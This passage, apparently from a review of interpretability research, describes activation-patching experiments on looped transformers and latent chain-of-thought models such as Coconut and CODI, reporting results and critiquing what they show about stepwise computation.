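Suppose seven transfers take the letter from Alice to Carol in each of two prompts. Carol then passes it to David in the first prompt and to Emma in the second. The first prompt's question starts with Alice, so the answer is David. The second prompt's question starts with someone else, and its answer is Bob.

Wu and colleagues copied the attention patterns of sixteen heads from the first run into the second, at the fourth iteration. They had chosen these heads on separate data. As in the graph models, copying the patterns should make the second run follow its own link from Carol and answer Emma, while copying the heads' complete outputs should make it answer David. The table shows the answers for 256 pairs:

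| Copied into the second run | Bob | David | Emma | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 252 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Patterns | 37 | 0 | 182 | 37 |
| Complete outputs | 5 | 240 | 7 | 4 |
| Values only | 221 | 0 | 24 | 11 |
| Patterns of other heads in the same layers | 251 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Patterns from the wrong iteration | 137 | 3 | 0 | 116 |

The patterns produced the predicted answer in 71.1 percent of cases, and the complete outputs did so in 93.8 percent. Names with several tokens did not affect the scores, since scoring the first token gave the same result as scoring the whole name for every pair.

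The pattern swap tests one step, the last transfer. Emma is the answer to neither question, so the model could produce that answer only by applying the second prompt's link to the holder from the first. The swap doesn't test the seven transfers before the last one. In a ring of ten, seven transfers forward lead to the same person as three transfers back, so the model may have found Carol by a shorter route.

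The model could also have found the final answer by going back two transfers from Alice. In the first prompt, David passes the letter to Emma and Emma passes it to Alice, so this search would end at David's sentence. If each person's sentence is in the same place in both prompts, copying the pattern would probably have produced David in the second run, but it never did. The result therefore favours a forward lookup at the end of the walk. It applies to a model that could walk eight steps only with a trained change to its state, and Wu and colleagues tested only one such model.

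#### Transferring the steering

In a second experiment, both runs had the same prompt, but only the steered run received the trained change. Copying the patterns of the sixteen heads from the steered run into the unsteered run raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 248 of 256, close to the steered run's 251. Copying the unsteered patterns into the steered run reduced its correct answers to 0. Copying only the values also gave 0 correct answers, as did copying patterns from an unrelated prompt, from the second iteration or from other heads.

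These numbers are higher than those for the first experiment, but they are weaker evidence about the algorithm because the predicted answer is the same as the steered run's own answer. By the fourth iteration, the steered patterns may already point to the sentence that contains this answer, so the unsteered run only has to read it. The experiment shows that these patterns carry the result of the earlier computation, but not that the unsteered model did any of that computation.

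A third experiment supports the choice of heads. In three layers, Wu and colleagues replaced the queries, which determine where each head attends, with those from a question with a different start. Correct answers fell from 251 to 2. Restoring the original outputs of the sixteen chosen heads repaired all 249 errors, while restoring those of sixteen other heads in the same layers repaired none. This shows that the chosen heads matter for the answer, but it doesn't test what they compute.

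#### Training in a schedule

Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned Ouro on a task that uses lists of 24 words. Each step of the task removes the first pair of neighbouring opposites, such as "near far", and the model must name the pair removed at a given step. One version, trained with a loss after every iteration, removed one pair per iteration. Another version, trained with a loss only at the end, already answered 255 of 256 questions about steps 1 to 4 correctly after its third iteration.

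After training a linear change for each version, Wu and colleagues asked for steps 5 to 8. The version trained only on final answers got 98.0 percent right, while the version trained with a loss at every iteration got 7.8 percent. So although a loss at every iteration makes the schedule easy to test, it may also produce a different computation from the one the experimenter wanted to study.

### Changing the order of the layers

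An experimenter can also change the operations that act on a state instead of replacing the state itself. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) compared four language models that each perform 24 layer computations. The first is an ordinary transformer. The second is a grown model, which started shallow and gained depth during training by duplicating its middle layers. The third applies the same four layers six times. The fourth has four separate layers at each end and a block of four layers in the middle that it applies four times.

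They exchanged single layers in the middle of each model and measured how well it could predict the last word of a passage and follow assignments such as a = 3, b = 8, c = a to find c. The fully looped model got much worse at both. The other three, including the one that loops only its middle, were more robust. Exchanging blocks of two layers gave the same ranking.

The fully looped model therefore depends more on the order of its layers, but this doesn't show that its iterations carry out steps in order. All its iterations use the same four layers, so exchanging two whole iterations would change nothing. The experiment changes the order of layers within an iteration, and a model that gradually refines a guess could be just as sensitive to this change as one that follows a chain of assignments.

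A different intervention is more useful for choosing where to swap. Kapl and colleagues removed one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer and measured how much the later layer's output changed. In the looped models, one layer in every four depended on most of the layers before it. An experimenter who expects a value to move between iterations could start by swapping the inputs to these layers.

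### Hidden vectors as thoughts

In Coconut and CODI, unlike in looped models, each new hidden vector joins the input, and later steps can attend to all the earlier vectors as well as to the question. Whenever a swap overwrites one vector, the model can therefore still use the question and the other vectors to reach the answer. Li and colleagues and Liang and Pan both used models with six such vectors. Coconut learns them from the loss on the visible answer. CODI also learns to match its state just before the answer to that of a version that writes out its steps.

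#### Setting one vector to zero

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested Coconut and CODI models in three sizes, the largest with about 4 billion parameters. They set one of the six vectors to zero, let the model recompute the later ones and checked whether the answer changed. On GSM8K, several models changed 10 to 20 percent of their answers or more. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, the share mostly stayed below 10 percent. Zeroing a vector in the middle often had the largest effect. Coconut was generally more sensitive than CODI, and larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones.

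These figures show that some vectors affect the answer, but they don't show what those vectors contain, because any change of answer was counted. A vector of zeros is also unlike anything the model normally produces, so some answers may have changed for that reason alone.

Li and colleagues also had the models answer after each step. On CommonsenseQA, most questions that the models could solve were solved within the first few steps. On GSM8K, the number of solved questions often kept rising up to the sixth step. But a question counts as solved from the first step that gives the right answer, even if a later step gives a wrong one. This count can't fall, so a model whose guesses merely vary from step to step would also appear to improve.

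One experiment traced connections between steps by setting a vector to zero and measuring how much the answer's probabilities changed at each later step. In models that write out their reasoning, the strongest effects usually ran from one step to the next. In Coconut and CODI, the strongest effects often skipped steps, and Coconut tended to connect early steps directly to the last. This is evidence against a strict chain in which each vector affects only the next one. The models could still be using a step-by-step algorithm, because a later step may look up a value that an earlier one stored.

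#### Removing and transplanting whole sequences

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) removed all the hidden vectors, and only 10.7 percent of answers changed. When they kept the first vector and removed the rest, 8.7 percent changed. They nevertheless call the early vectors critical.

They then replaced the entire sequence of hidden vectors with one from another problem, which changed 2.5 percent of answers. Doing the same with written reasoning changed 95 percent. The answer moved towards the other problem's answer in 48.3 percent of cases with hidden vectors and 30 percent with written reasoning, which they interpret as the transfer of a reasoning plan. This interpretation claims more than the result supports, because 48.3 percent is no better than chance if movement in either direction is equally likely. Using the wrong problem's vectors also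 harmed performance less than using none, so the model may depend more on having some vectors in these positions than on their particular content.

Small edits to an early vector had larger effects. Turning it towards a state associated with the answer changed 21.5 percent of answers, and adjusting it by one step of gradient descent changed 24.1 percent. But these edits use information about the desired answer, so they may supply the answer itself instead of changing an intermediate value. Chang and colleagues show that the vectors can influence the answer, but do not test a named step.

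#### Restoring an intermediate value

Liang and Pan came closest to such a test, using a small CODI model with three layers. With two steps, their multiply-and-add task described earlier becomes

s(2) = x(1) · x(2) + 1 and s(3) = s(2) · x(3) + 1,

where x(1), x(2) and x(3) are the inputs and the modulus is 50. They changed one input number and copied states from the original run into the changed one. The table shows how often this restored the original answer, taking the most effective layer at each position:

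| Position of the copied state | After changing x(2) | After changing x(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the hidden steps | 100% | not reported |
| First hidden vector | about 80% | 0% |
| Second hidden vector | about 70% | 0% |
| Later hidden vectors | 0% | 0% |
| Position where the answer comes out | not reported | 100% |

The early positions therefore contain something that depends on x(2), but they do not contain the final answer. If they did, copying them after a change to x(3) would have restored the answer. Changes to x(1) gave a similar pattern to changes to x(2). The last number, x(3), affects the answer by a separate route. This was also true of the last number in longer chains, where copying the hidden vectors again failed to restore the answer after that number changed.

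Liang and Pan could read the intermediate value s(2) from all six hidden vectors, yet restoring it at the later ones had no effect. The later copies may be unused, but the experiment doesn't prove that the model could do without them. The early vectors still held the wrong value when a later vector was restored, and the model may combine early and later values. Removing the later vectors from an ordinary run would directly test whether the model needs them.

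The experiment also doesn't establish that the early positions hold s(2). It can't rule out that they hold x(1) and x(2) separately, because both runs had the same x(3) and the prediction was always the original run's own answer. Two further swaps would help. Suppose the first run has inputs 2, 3 and 4, which give s(2) = 7 and the answer 29, and the second has inputs 5, 2 and 6, which give s(2) = 11 and the answer 17. Copying the early positions from the second run into the first should give 11 · 4 + 1 = 45, which neither run gives on its own. A third run with inputs 6, 1 and 9 also has s(2) = 7, so copying only that value into the first run should leave its answer at 29. A model that kept x(1) and x(2) separately could pass both tests if the copy moved them together, so the experimenter would also need to try replacing one of them alone.
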